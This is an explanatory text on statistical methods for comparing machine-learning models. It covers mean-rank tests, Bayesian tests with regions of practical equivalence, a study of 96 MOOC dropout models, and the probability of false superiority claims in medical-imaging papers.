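Every rescaling therefore involves an assumption about how much a difference in scores matters. If we know how the models will be used, it is better to state the value of a difference directly, as in the bank example. Otherwise, we can ask whether algorithm A is more likely than algorithm B to produce the better classifier on a task of this kind. This question, which Lacoste and colleagues proposed in 2012 and Williams describes, needs no common scale. But it ignores the size of the differences, so an algorithm can come out ahead by doing slightly better on most tasks and much worse on the rest.

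### When other models change the verdict

Average ranks have a defect that average scores do not. The rank gap between two algorithms can depend on which others are in the comparison. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, show this with five imaginary algorithms and 20 data sets:

| Algorithm | Accuracy on data sets 1–10 | Accuracy on data sets 11–20 | Average accuracy | Average rank |
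| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50% | 80% | 65% | 4 |
| B | 80% | 50% | 65% | 2.5 |
| C | 55% | 45% | 50% | 4.5 |
| D | 60% | 85% | 72.5% | 2.5 |
| E | 65% | 90% | 77.5% | 1.5 |

A and B each beat the other ten times, always by 30 points, so any sensible test of A against B alone gives p = 1. But when B wins, the other three algorithms rank between them and A comes fifth, whereas when A wins, B comes second. Their average ranks therefore differ by 1.5, which is more than the 1.4 needed for significance.

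Strong rivals can instead hide a real difference. Benavoli and colleagues simulated an algorithm B that beats A on about 86% of data sets, and three others that beat both on almost every data set. With 20 data sets, the sign test detected B's advantage 94% of the time, but the test based on average ranks did so only 4.6% of the time. Adding the three rivals leaves the gap between A's and B's average ranks unchanged but more than doubles the gap the test requires, so B has to beat A on all 20 data sets for the test to detect a difference.

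This also happens with real results. On 54 data sets, naive Bayes, a standard classifier, differed significantly from an improved version in seven of the ten possible groups of four algorithms but not in the other three, even though neither classifier's scores changed from group to group. The Wilcoxon test gives p = 0.0002 for this pair, whichever other algorithms are present.

Demšar's own table has the same weakness. If we remove C4.5+cf and rerank the other three algorithms, the gap in average rank between plain C4.5 and C4.5+m+cf becomes 0.96 and the critical difference falls to 0.89. C4.5+m+cf is now significantly better than plain C4.5 under the Nemenyi test, although it was not when C4.5+cf was included.

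A researcher could exploit this by adding weaker copies of a new algorithm. Suppose the new algorithm and an old one each win half the time, and four copies always finish just behind the new one. The new algorithm is second when the old one wins, but the old one is sixth, behind all the copies, when the new one wins. The new algorithm's average rank is therefore 1.5 and the old one's is 3.5, even though they are equally likely to win. This can happen without intent to deceive, since papers often include several versions of the method they propose.

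Benavoli and colleagues recommend the Wilcoxon or sign test for each pair, with a correction for the number of comparisons. Adding other algorithms doesn't change either test's p-value for a pair, but the correction still depends on them. The Wilcoxon test of C4.5+m against plain C4.5 gives a p-value of about 0.011 by the normal approximation. This is significant at the 0.05 level if it is the only comparison, but not if it is the smallest of six p-values, because Holm's threshold is then 0.0083.

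Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues measured how much the significant differences among a few classifiers depend on which others are in the comparison. They used 23 classifiers of time series (measurements in order of time) and 108 data sets. They kept four classifiers fixed and added every possible set of four from the other 19, which made 3,876 comparisons. The Wilcoxon test with Holm's correction gave four different patterns of significant differences among the fixed classifiers, depending on which four they added. The most common pattern appeared in fewer than half of the comparisons.

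They would therefore drop the correction, since a researcher can make a new method look "not significantly worse" than the best one by adding more algorithms. Benavoli and colleagues would keep the correction to control false positives. The disagreement is partly about what people want to claim. A researcher who searches many pairs and reports the most striking one needs a correction, but someone who planned to compare two particular algorithms has less reason to change the verdict because the table contains others.

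As an alternative to average ranks, Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues propose a matrix that gives three facts about each pair: the average difference, the number of wins, ties and losses, and an uncorrected Wilcoxon p-value. These are some of their results for time-series classifiers:

| Comparison | Average lead in accuracy | Wins / ties / losses | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiROCKET over ROCKET | 0.0119 | 63 / 10 / 35 | 0.0023 |
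| ROCKET over InceptionTime | 0.0041 | 58 / 7 / 43 | 0.1549 |
| H-InceptionTime over InceptionTime | 0.0033 | 51 / 21 / 36 | 0.0489 |

ROCKET has a larger average lead over InceptionTime than H-InceptionTime does, but the evidence for ROCKET's lead is weaker, which the averages alone would not show.

By default, the matrix lists the algorithms in order of average accuracy, because adding or removing an algorithm cannot change the order of the others. That is a good reason to use the average, but accuracies on different data sets still may not be commensurable. Webb, a co-author of the paper, had doubted such averages in 2000.

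Pairwise comparisons also do not always produce a ranking. Suppose three algorithms rank A–B–C on one data set, B–C–A on a second and C–A–B on a third. A beats B on two data sets, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so none of them is best. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) study such cycles in benchmarks that combine several measures, such as accuracy and efficiency. They identify conditions on the rankings that allow a consistent overall order, and check which benchmarks meet those conditions.

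### Predicting the next winner

A researcher can estimate each algorithm's chance of coming first on a new data set from the share of past data sets it won. Painsky (2026), in *Who is the Winning Algorithm?*, argues that this estimate wastes information, because second and third places also help predict which algorithm will win next.

In Demšar's table, plain C4.5 came first outright twice and C4.5+cf only once, so counting wins favours plain C4.5. But C4.5+cf came second four times, while plain C4.5 never came second outright. Giving second places enough weight would put C4.5+cf ahead.

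Painsky's estimate of an algorithm's chance of winning is

(w₁ × first places + w₂ × second places + w₃ × third places)/n

where n is the number of data sets and the weights add up to 1. To choose the weights, the method leaves out one data set at a time, estimates the chances from the rest, and checks how much probability it gave to the algorithm that actually won. The weights must not increase from first place to third. If first places alone predict best, the method can put all the weight on them.

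Painsky applied this to TabZilla, a benchmark of difficult tabular data sets. CatBoost and XGBoost, two methods based on decision trees, each won on 26.7% of the data sets, but XGBoost came second 16 times and CatBoost five times. The new estimate gave XGBoost a 27.8% chance of winning on a future data set and CatBoost a 24.5% chance.

To test the method, Painsky estimated the chances on some data sets and scored them on the others. On TabZilla, the average loss was 1.78, compared with 1.86 for counting wins. Equivalently, the geometric mean of the probability given to the actual winner rose from about 16% to 17%. The improvement was statistically significant but small, and smaller still on two other large collections of results.

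How researchers summarize the results can matter more than this gain in accuracy. In a study of 20 models on 111 data sets, AutoGluon came first whether the models were ranked by number of wins, by average rank or by Painsky's method. The next two places went to a support vector machine and a neural network called ResNet when ranked by wins, but to CatBoost and LightGBM under the other two methods. Counting wins favors models that win occasionally and do badly elsewhere over consistent runners-up, which do better under the other two methods.

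Painsky's method assumes that the rankings on different data sets are independent and come from the same distribution, so it cannot predict the winner on a new kind of problem. It also doesn't account for how large a win is. Because an algorithm's chance of winning depends on which others are compared, two nearly identical algorithms may split the wins that either would have had alone. Painsky therefore advises leaving out algorithms that are not serious contenders. In one collection of 179 classifiers, many were the same algorithm in different software, and Painsky kept only the 51 from a single package before estimating which would win.

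## Ninety-six models of student dropout judged by three methods

Demšar's example had four versions of one algorithm, but many researchers now compare dozens or even thousands of models. With more models, a lucky winner is more likely, and any correction for multiple comparisons has to be stricter. Gardner and Brooks built 96 models that predict which students will drop out of an online course. They judged the same scores by the naïve average, with a significance test, and with a Bayesian test that estimates the probability that two models perform about equally well.

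### How researchers compare dropout models

Massive open online courses, or MOOCs, let anyone enrol, often for free. *Student Success Prediction in MOOCs* (Gardner and Brooks, 2017) reports that about 90% of the people who enrol do not finish. A small teaching team cannot watch over thousands of students, so researchers have tried to build models that identify those who may need help.

Gardner and Brooks reviewed 87 of these experiments, many of them from the field's leading journals and conferences:

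| How the researchers compared models | Experiments |
| --- | --- |
| With no statistical test | 51 |
| With a t-test | 5 |
| With another significance test | 5 |
| No comparison, or a model meant only to explain | 24 |

The published categories add up to 85, not 87. Of the 61 experiments that did compare models, 84% relied on the naïve average.

None of the 87 experiments reported scores for individual folds, so readers could not tell how much the scores varied. Nearly half covered a single course. Fewer than a fifth compared only one or two models, and in another fifth the researchers didn't report how many they had compared. One experiment evaluated at least 1,400 models and another more than 10,000, but nobody corrected for the number of comparisons. In 20 experiments the researchers didn't mention how they had chosen their models' settings, so they may have tried more models than it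 appears.

Gardner and Brooks suggest four reasons for the habit, though they admit they can't be certain. Popular machine-learning software searches through many models automatically but rarely includes tests for comparing them. Computing power has grown faster than the statistical methods for experiments of this size, and many researchers never learned those methods. Researchers also have little incentive to test, because reviewers don't ask for it and a non-significant result might make a paper harder to publish.

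### The experiment

The data covered 117,028 active students in 48 sessions of 17 University of Michigan courses, where a session is one run of a course. The models had to predict whether a student would show any activity in the final week.

Gardner and Brooks gave the models four sets of inputs. The first contained click counts, such as visits to quiz pages, and the number of active days. The second described the student's forum posts, including their length and tone, and the third covered marks and submissions. The fourth combined the other three.

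| Algorithm | Settings tried |
| --- | --- |
| Decision tree | 4 |
| Logistic regression with a ridge penalty | 5 |
| AdaBoost, which combines many decision trees | 6 |
| Support vector machine | 5 |
| Naive Bayes | 4 |

Combining these 24 pairs of algorithm and setting with four sets of inputs gives 96 models. For every session, the researchers ran two-fold cross-validation five times, using the same folds for all the models. Each model therefore had ten AUCs per session, and the experiment produced 46,080 in all.

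### Three verdicts on the same scores

The table shows the 19 models with the best average ranks, grouped by algorithm and inputs:

| Models | Inputs | Average AUC | Average rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree (1 version) | All | 0.901 | 3.4 |
| AdaBoost (3) | All | 0.897–0.899 | 4.0–5.2 |
| AdaBoost (3) | Clicks | 0.887–0.890 | 6.7–8.7 |
| Naive Bayes (4) | Clicks | 0.788–0.872 | 10.7–19.3 |
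| Logistic regression (5) | All | 0.752–0.780 | 19.5–24.3 |
| Logistic regression (3) | Clicks | 0.750 | 24.6–24.7 |

Under the naïve average method, the decision tree wins and every other model loses, including a version of AdaBoost that trails by 0.002.

Gardner and Brooks used the Friedman test followed by the Nemenyi test, which compares average ranks. With 96 models, two average ranks must differ by at least 22.6 for the difference to be significant. The tree's average rank is 3.4, so the test finds no significant difference between it and any model with an average rank better than 26.0, which includes all 19 in the table. Some of these models predict much less accurately than the tree. Given one student who dropped out and one who stayed, the tree assigns the higher risk to the student who dropped out about 90% of the time, while the weakest logistic regressions do so only 75% of the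 time. The test found a significant difference in 44% of all 4,560 pairs of models.

The Bayesian test gave a much shorter list. Gardner and Brooks treated two models as practically equivalent if their AUCs differed by less than 0.01. Only the three versions of AdaBoost that used all the inputs had a probability above 95% of being equivalent to the tree, so the list had four models, including the tree. Gardner and Brooks write that all six AdaBoost models in their table are within 0.01 of the tree, but in their own figures the three that used only clicks have AUCs 0.011 to 0.014 lower than the tree's.

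All three methods ranked the same tree first. Someone who only needed a model to deploy would have chosen it without any test and had no reason to regret it. The tree is also the easiest of the four best models to interpret, so using interpretability as the usual tie-breaker would not have changed the choice.

The Bayesian result contradicts the claim that decision trees beat AdaBoost at predicting dropout, which a researcher might have made from the averages alone. The result would also have affected the choice of model if the top two scores had been reversed. AdaBoost would then have had the highest average, but an instructor who wanted to understand the predictions could have chosen the decision tree with little to lose.

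We could have picked the same four models without a Bayesian test, by going down the list of average AUCs and ignoring gaps under 0.01. The test adds an estimate of how far we can rely on that list, given how much the differences vary between folds and sessions.

The experiment can't show which list is right, because nobody knows the models' true performance. Gardner and Brooks also trained and tested each model on students from the same session. Those students' final-week activity is known only after the course ends, so a model for a live course would have to learn from earlier sessions, and a different model might then rank first.

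### Why the significance test separated so few models

Much of the failure to separate the 19 models comes from the particular test used, though Gardner and Brooks present it as a failure of significance testing in general. With 96 models, they would have needed about 94 sessions instead of 48 to separate the tree from the best logistic regression, which trails it by 16 ranks and 0.12 in AUC.

Some of the 96 models were also near copies of each other. Turning probability smoothing on or off in Naive Bayes left the average rank and average AUC unchanged to three decimal places. The 19 models include four such pairs. Every copy adds to the number of models and so raises the critical difference for all the others.

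Testing each pair separately avoids much of this problem. Even with the sign test and a Bonferroni correction for all 4,560 pairs, a difference would be significant if one model beat the other on 40 of the 48 sessions. The tree probably beat most of the logistic regressions that often, since its average rank is so far from theirs.

Both tests that Gardner and Brooks used treat the 48 sessions as independent, although they come from only 17 courses. If results from the same course have a correlation of 0.5, the 48 sessions carry about as much information as 25 independent ones. The Bayesian probabilities may therefore be too close to 0 or 1, and even the critical difference of 22.6 ranks may be too small.

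### How the Bayesian test works

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible value is before the experiment. Combining it with the data gives a posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each value is afterwards. Gardner and Brooks used the Bayesian hierarchical correlated t-test, developed by Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*. For two dropout models, it works like this:

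1. Subtract one model's AUC from the other's on every fold, which gives ten differences per session.
2. Treat these ten as noisy measurements of the session's true difference, and allow for the correlation between them.
3. Treat the true differences of the 48 sessions as a sample from a wider population of courses, with its own average and spread.
4. Estimate all these quantities together, and use them to predict the difference on a new course.

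The second step assumes, as the corrected t-test does, that the correlation equals the test set's share of the data. That share is one half in two-fold cross-validation, so the ten differences carry less information than two independent ones would. The third step uses a Student t distribution for the true differences because it allows for outliers better than a normal distribution does.

Estimating the sessions together leads to shrinkage, which pulls each session's estimate towards the overall average. In a simplified version of the model, the estimate for a session is

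w × (the session's own average) + (1 − w) × (the average over all sessions)

with w = σ₀²/(σ₀² + σₙ²). Here σ₀ is the spread of the true differences between sessions, and σₙ is the standard error of one session's average. Suppose one session shows a difference of 0.030 and the overall average is 0.005. If σ₀ is 0.01 and σₙ is 0.02, then w is 0.2 and the estimate for that session falls to 0.010. A more precise measurement would shrink less.

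Corani and colleagues prove that shrinkage reduces the average squared error of these estimates if the model has the right average and spread. In a simulation with 50 data sets, it cut the error by two thirds compared with the plain cross-validated averages.

### Three probabilities

The test's result depends on the region of practical equivalence, or ROPE, which was 0.01 AUC in either direction for the dropout models. On a new course, the true difference between two models could be below this region, inside it or above it. The software draws thousands of plausible sets of values from the posterior, calculates the probability of each outcome for every draw, and counts how often each outcome was the most likely.

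Corani and colleagues illustrate this with three draws:

| Draw | First model better | Equivalent | Second model better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Share of draws in which this was most likely | 33% | 67% | 0% |

A reported probability of 95% for equivalence therefore means that equivalence was the most likely of the three outcomes in 95% of the draws, not that the difference on the next course has a 95% chance of being under 0.01. If every draw gave probabilities of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30, the test would give 100% for equivalence, although the difference on a new course would probably fall outside the region. Williams averages the probabilities over the draws instead. In the example with three draws, this gives 38% for the first model, 52% for equivalence and 10% for the second model.

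### How the test performs when the answer is known

Corani and colleagues simulated pairs of classifiers with a known average difference in accuracy and compared their test with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. These were the results with 50 data sets and a ROPE of 0.01:

| True average difference | Wilcoxon test significant | Bayesian test declares equivalence | Bayesian test declares a difference |
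| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | About 5% | About 70% | Never |
| 0.005 | About 25% | About 40% | Never |

The Wilcoxon test's result in the second row is correct, because the classifiers do differ. But the difference is too small to matter by the researchers' standard, and more data sets would make a significant result even more likely.

The Bayesian test is more conservative, so it misses more real differences than the Wilcoxon test, especially those just outside the region. It detected them about as often once the true difference exceeded about 0.02. In a harder simulation, with 36 data sets that didn't follow the model's assumptions, both tests detected a real advantage only about 28% of the time.

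The two tests can also reach opposite conclusions on real data. Corani and colleagues compared a decision-tree algorithm with a slightly modified version on 54 data sets. The modified version usually scored higher, so the Wilcoxon test found it significantly better. But nearly all the differences were tiny, and the Bayesian test put the probability of practical equivalence at essentially 100%, even when the range of differences treated as equivalent was half as wide.

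### Significance tests or Bayesian estimation

Benavoli and colleagues want researchers to abandon significance tests. They argue that no two classifiers are ever exactly equal, so researchers already know the answer when they test for exact equality. Researchers want the probability that one model is better, which a p-value does not provide. They also cannot tell from a non-significant result whether two models are equivalent or the data are too few.

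Their own comparisons show the practical effect. They tested ten pairs of classifiers on each of 54 data sets, or 540 comparisons in all, with both the corrected t-test and its Bayesian counterpart for a single data set:

| Corrected t-test | Bayesian: different | Bayesian: equivalent | Bayesian: undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Significant (199) | 142 | 6 | 51 |
| Not significant (341) | 0 | 74 | 267 |

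The Bayesian test found fewer differences but gave slightly more conclusive results overall, because it could also find equivalence. It still left 318 of the 540 comparisons undecided.

Williams makes a similar case in 2026, using a comparison of a graph neural network and a language model. On Danish–English sentences, the graph network was significantly better by a standard test (p = 0.045). Williams looked at the sentence pairs that only one model got right and treated any split between about 45:55 and 55:45 as practically equal. The probability that the graph network was better by more than this margin was 57%, and the probability of practical equivalence was 43%, which describes the evidence more usefully than the word "significant".

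The two schools differ less than this suggests. For a single data set, Benavoli and colleagues choose a prior that makes the Bayesian calculation numerically identical to the corrected t-test. The posterior is centred on the observed average difference, so the model with the higher average is always more likely to be better. The Bayesian method interprets the numbers differently and uses a region of practical equivalence instead of exact equality.

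Frequentist tests can use a region too. An equivalence test starts by assuming that the difference is too large to ignore, and a significant result is evidence that it is small. So Gardner and Brooks are wrong to suggest that frequentist methods can never support equivalence. *Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule* (2026), which compares two ways of combining sensor data into maps, used such a test on nine comparisons. The test found equivalence in five, and a Bayesian analysis reached the same conclusion on all nine.

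The claim that models are never exactly equal is also doubtful for searches over many models. The two smoothing settings for naive Bayes gave indistinguishable results in Gardner and Brooks's own table.

A 95% threshold is a convention in Bayesian tests as well. Benavoli and colleagues show that it makes sense if drawing a wrong conclusion is 20 times as bad as drawing none. A researcher making a scientific claim might accept that ratio. But if an instructor has to install one of two models and both cost the same to run, the sensible choice is the one more likely to be better, even if that probability is only 60%.

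### Who decides what is too small to matter?

Corani and colleagues call 0.01 a sensible default margin but say that there are "no uniquely correct" limits. Judging by the average AUCs in the dropout experiment, the top family would contain three models with a margin of 0.003, four with 0.005 or 0.01, seven with 0.015, and nine with 0.03. Reporting results for several margins, as Corani and colleagues suggest, lets readers apply their own.

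Other researchers define the region differently. When a score has no obvious meaning, Williams uses a tenth of the standard deviation of the differences. *SELU* (2025), a benchmark of language models on software-engineering tasks, uses a tenth of the observed effect size. The region then gets wider as the observed difference grows, which defeats the purpose of deciding in advance which differences matter.

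Practical equivalence also doesn't divide models neatly into groups. *Benchmarking Pretrained Molecular Embedding Models For Molecular Representation Learning* (2025) points out that two models can each be equivalent to a third without being equivalent to each other. In the dropout table, the best AdaBoost model that used only clicks is 0.011 behind the tree but less than 0.01 behind all three AdaBoost models in the top family, so whether it belongs to the family depends on which member we compare it with.

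Using a single margin also assumes that a difference of 0.01 means the same on every course. Gardner and Brooks criticise the naïve average for needing comparable scores, but the Bayesian test needs them too, as Williams acknowledges. It shrinks each course's difference towards the average for the others, which makes little sense if the differences aren't comparable. The assumption is easier to defend here than for Demšar's datasets, which cover subjects as different as mushrooms and tumours, because every model here predicts the same outcome for similar courses. But a gain of 0.01 may still help more students on one course than on another.

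The prior can also matter. Corani and colleagues tried two reasonable priors for how common outliers are. For one pair of classifiers, the probability that the leader was practically better was 87% with one prior and 95% with the other.

### Does a Bayesian have to worry about 4,560 comparisons?

If all 96 dropout models were equally good, uncorrected tests at the 0.05 level would produce about 228 false positives among the 4,560 pairs. Gardner and Brooks say that large numbers of comparisons are generally not a concern in a Bayesian analysis, citing *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009).

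Gelman and colleagues argue that researchers should worry about getting the direction of a difference wrong or badly misjudging its size, rather than about false positives, because true effects are rarely exactly zero. They propose putting everything being compared into one hierarchical model, which pulls the estimates towards each other, more strongly when the data are noisy. Classical corrections don't change the estimates and only widen the intervals.

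In a simple version, shrinkage multiplies the usual test statistic for a difference by

1/√(1 + σ_y²/σ_θ²)

where σ_y is the standard error of each estimate and σ_θ is the spread of the true effects. If the standard error is twice the spread, a statistic of 2.5 falls to 1.1 and is no longer significant.

Gelman and colleagues tested this with simulations based on a study of exam coaching in eight schools. They compared every pair of schools in 1,000 simulated experiments, with small true differences between the schools:

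| | Separate estimates | Hierarchical model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons that were significant | 7% | 0.5% |
| Significant comparisons with the right direction | 63% | 89% |
| Experiments with at least one significant comparison | 47% | 5% |

With the hierarchical model, far fewer comparisons were significant, but a larger share of those were correct. Even when the true differences were twice as large, only 3% of comparisons were significant, against 12% with separate estimates. Gelman and colleagues accept finding fewer differences in exchange for more reliable comparisons, so making many comparisons still has a drawback.

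This argument doesn't fully cover the dropout experiment. Gelman and colleagues compare schools, and they shrink the schools' effects towards each other. Gardner and Brooks analysed each pair of models separately. Their test shrinks the results for individual sessions towards that pair's average, but it doesn't use the other 94 models to shrink the average. The tree also became the reference because it had the highest of 96 scores, so its lead is probably somewhat inflated.

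The ROPE offers some protection, since a chance lead has to exceed 0.01 before the test counts it as a difference. Corani and colleagues saw no false claims of a difference when they simulated equivalent classifiers, but they tested one pair at a time and didn't simulate a search for the best of 96.

Other Bayesians do adjust for the number of comparisons. A Bayes factor measures how strongly the data support one hypothesis over another, and *Flexible Bayesian Multiple Comparison Adjustment Using Dirichlet Process and Beta-Binomial Model Priors* (2022) notes that it stays the same however many hypotheses a researcher tests. The adjustment therefore has to come from the prior. *Comparison of Bayesian and Frequentist Multiplicity Correction For Testing Mutually Exclusive Hypotheses* (2016) also checks whether a Bayesian correction controls false positives, and favours methods that make sense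 in both Bayesian and frequentist terms.

Williams thinks a posterior distribution and a ROPE reduce the problem, and recommends comparing each model with one reference model. For the dropout models, this would mean 95 comparisons instead of 4,560. A hierarchical model over all the algorithms would be closer to what Gelman and colleagues propose, but Williams leaves it to future work because comparing pairs is simpler.

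Simple shrinkage treats the models as interchangeable before their results are known, but a tree with all the inputs has more in common with another tree than with a naive Bayes model that uses only forum posts. Gelman and colleagues warn against ignoring this kind of structure. A better shrinkage model would include separate effects for the algorithm, its settings and its inputs, so that each of the 96 results would help to estimate the performance of the other models.

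## Medical-imaging papers that claim superiority from the highest mean

Medical-imaging researchers often call the model with the highest average score the best, whether or not they use cross-validation. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 347 papers from the 2023 conference on Medical Image Computing and Computer-Assisted Intervention (MICCAI), which accepted fewer than a third of submissions. For the papers that gave enough detail, it estimated the probability that the top-scoring method was really no better than the runner-up.

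### Bold numbers and small gains

The papers covered two kinds of task. In classification, a model assigns each image to a category, such as benign or malignant, and the most common score is accuracy. In segmentation, a model outlines something in the image, such as an organ or a tumour, and the most common score is the Dice coefficient. This is twice the area shared by the model's outline and a reference outline, divided by the sum of the areas inside the two outlines, so a perfect match scores 1.

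More than 80% of the papers printed the best method's average in bold, but few tested whether its lead could be due to chance:

| | Classification | Segmentation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers | 126 | 221 |
| Tested statistical significance | 13% | 10% |
| Used a test set | 65% | 76% |
| Median size of the test set | 500 images | 62 images |
| Median lead of the best method over the second | 0.01 (accuracy) | 0.01 (Dice) |

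Many of these papers used a held-out test set, so the problem also occurs outside cross-validation. A held-out set makes the statistics easier because one fitted model makes all the predictions, which leaves no overlapping training sets to correct for. If the images are independent, an ordinary paired standard error is enough to compare two fitted models. But the scores still depend on which images happen to be in the test set, and a lead of 0.01 in accuracy on 500 images is a difference of only five correct predictions.

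More than half of the papers gave no measure of uncertainty. The others most often gave a standard deviation, but only five segmentation papers and no classification papers calculated it on an independent test set. An earlier paper by the same group, *Confidence intervals uncovered* (2024), reports that just one of the 221 segmentation papers gave a confidence interval. By contrast, the US Food and Drug Administration requires confidence intervals when a company seeks approval for a medical device that uses AI, as *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) notes.

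A confidence interval from a small test set can be misleading. André and colleagues simulated test sets of different sizes, based on the results of 19 models on each of 24 tasks, and checked how often a 95% interval contained the true performance. Reliable intervals needed from a few dozen to several thousand images, depending on the task, the score and how the score was averaged.

### The probability of a false claim

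Let A be the method with the highest reported score and B the runner-up, and let θ_A and θ_B be their true scores on an unlimited supply of similar images. Christodoulou and colleagues define the probability of a false claim as

P(θ_A ≤ θ_B | reported results)

This is the probability that B is at least as good as A, given the results in the paper. A p-value cannot give this probability, because calculating a p-value requires assuming that A is no better than B.

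Calculating a probability for the true scores requires a prior. Christodoulou and colleagues used flat priors, which favour neither method and carry very little information about the likely size of the difference between them. Since A has the higher reported score, the probability of a false claim cannot exceed 0.5, and would reach it only if the two scores were tied.

With flat priors, the result is also numerically close to a one-sided p-value. For segmentation, the formula is the same as for a one-sided paired t-test. Christodoulou and colleagues therefore in effect used the published figures to run the significance test that most authors had left out. Their 5% threshold is more lenient than the usual standard because it corresponds to a p-value of 0.10 in the more common two-sided test.

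### Model congruence

This probability also depends on how similarly the two methods perform on the same images, so the two averages are not enough to calculate it. Christodoulou and colleagues call this similarity "model congruence" and, for classification, define it as the share of images that both methods classify correctly.

Suppose A has an accuracy of 0.80 and B has 0.79 on 500 test images, and both are right on 67% of them. The images then divide up as follows:

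| | B right | B wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A right | 335 | 65 |
| A wrong | 60 | 40 |

Only the 125 images on which exactly one method is right help to separate them, and A wins those by 65 to 60. If d is the share of such images, g is the lead and n is the size of the test set, the standard error of the lead is

√((d − g²)/n) = √((0.25 − 0.0001)/500) ≈ 0.022

The lead of 0.01 is less than half a standard error, and the probability of a false claim is about one third.

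For segmentation, congruence is the correlation r between the two methods' Dice scores on the same images. If the scores have standard deviations s_A and s_B across images, the standard error of the lead is

√((s_A² + s_B² − 2 × s_A × s_B × r)/n)

A high correlation makes the standard error smaller, which is the usual benefit of pairing.

Papers almost never report congruence, so Christodoulou and colleagues estimated it from other data. For classification, they applied five neural-network designs to 12 medical-imaging tasks, and for segmentation they used 19 methods from an earlier competition, the Medical Segmentation Decathlon. The median congruence happened to be 0.67 in both cases, although the two measures are different. The researchers also had to estimate many of the segmentation standard deviations from the average Dice scores.

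The value chosen for congruence can determine the conclusion about a single paper. Two methods with accuracies of 0.80 and 0.79 must both be right on between 59% and 79% of the images. The probability of a false claim in the example is about 36% at the lower limit and under 2% at the upper limit, where A is right on every image that B gets right plus five more.

Researchers can measure congruence from their own results instead of guessing it. They can upload the score for each image to Claims Reloaded, an online tool based on the study. Reviewers who have only the paper can enter the published figures into the tool.

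### What the percentages mean

Christodoulou and colleagues could calculate the probability for 43 classification papers and 131 segmentation papers, which had a separate test set of known size and reported accuracy or Dice scores for at least two methods. They left out papers that used only cross-validation.

| Probability of a false claim | Classification papers | Segmentation papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
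| Above 5% | 86% | 53% |
| Above 30% | 58% | 25% |

In every paper, the method with the higher score is still more likely than not to be the better one, so the 86% figure doesn't mean that 86% of the classification papers named the wrong winner. If we take the estimated probabilities at face value, the figures in the table imply that the runner-up was at least as good in 19% to 38% of the classification papers and 9% to 23% of the segmentation papers.

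The classification figures may be too high because of how Christodoulou and colleagues handled impossible values of congruence. If two methods have accuracies of 0.95 and 0.94, both must be right on at least 89% of the images, so a congruence of 0.67 is impossible. In such cases they used the nearest possible value, here 0.89. But a congruence of 0.89 means that the two methods never fail on the same image, which is unlikely when some images are hard for any method. With 500 images, this value gives a 25% probability of a false claim. If both methods failed on the same 3% of images, the probability would be 16%.

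This problem affects pairs of methods with accuracies above about 0.84. For methods with accuracies below 0.67, the adjustment has the opposite effect and makes the lead look more certain than it is. Christodoulou and colleagues repeated the analysis with the lower and upper quartiles of their congruence estimates and report that they reached the same conclusions. The general finding is therefore more reliable than the probability for any one paper.

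Flat priors probably understate the probability of a false claim slightly. The median reported lead was only 0.01, which suggests that true differences between the top two methods are usually small. If we expect these differences to follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.02, the probability of a false claim in the example with 500 images rises from 33% to 38%. Someone with good reason to expect the new method to be better would get a lower probability.

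Authors may try several versions of their own method on the test set and report the best. The calculation does not account for this selection, which Christodoulou and colleagues name as a likely cause of false claims. On the other hand, they judged each paper on a single score, so the calculation does not count a method's lead on other measures in its favor.

All 43 papers come from one conference in one year. If we treat them as a random sample of similar classification papers, the 86% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. That is precise enough to show that fragile leads are common at this conference, but they may be less common in fields with larger test sets or larger gains.

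### How many images a gain of 0.01 needs

To bring the probability of a false claim down to 5%, a lead must be about 1.645 standard errors. For classification, the test set therefore needs about

n = 2.7 × (d − g²)/g²

images, where 2.7 is 1.645 squared. In the example with accuracies of 0.80 and 0.79, that makes about 6,800 images, nearly 14 times the median test set.

Christodoulou and colleagues say that a lead of 0.01 needs a test set "at least 8×" larger than the median, or about 4,000 images. The two answers differ because they assume different rates of disagreement. These are the results for a lead of 0.01:

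| Images on which exactly one method is right | Probability of a false claim with 500 images | Images needed for 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 16% | 1,400 |
| 10% | 24% | 2,700 |
| 15% | 28% | 4,100 |
| 25% | 33% | 6,800 |

A requirement of 4,000 images corresponds to disagreement on about 15% of them. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, reproduced the original calculations and found that a value of 0.737 best fitted the classification results. If that value is the runner-up's accuracy, a congruence of 0.67 implies disagreement on about 14% of images and a requirement of about 3,900 images, which would explain the published figure.

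The size of the lead affects the number of images required even more than the disagreement does. Doubling the lead to 0.02 reduces that number from 6,800 to about 1,700.

A researcher planning a study needs a larger test set than these figures suggest. If A's true lead is 0.01, its observed lead on 6,800 images will be smaller than 0.01 about half the time, and the probability of a false claim will then be above 5%. The researcher would need about 15,500 images to have an 80% chance of getting that probability below 5%.

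Segmentation needs fewer images. Sanchez and colleagues found that a standard deviation of 0.197 reproduced the segmentation results best. With that value and a congruence of 0.67, a lead of 0.01 on 62 images has a standard error of about 0.020, and a claim of superiority based on it has a 31% probability of being false. Reducing that probability to 5% would take about 690 images, close to Christodoulou and colleagues' estimate of ten times the median.

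Christodoulou and colleagues attribute the difference to how much information each image provides. A classifier is either right or wrong about an image, whereas a Dice score combines the results for many pixels. With the figures used here, one segmentation image provides about as much information as ten classification images. The median segmentation test set is about an eighth the size of the median classification test set, so a typical lead would be about equally uncertain in both kinds of paper.

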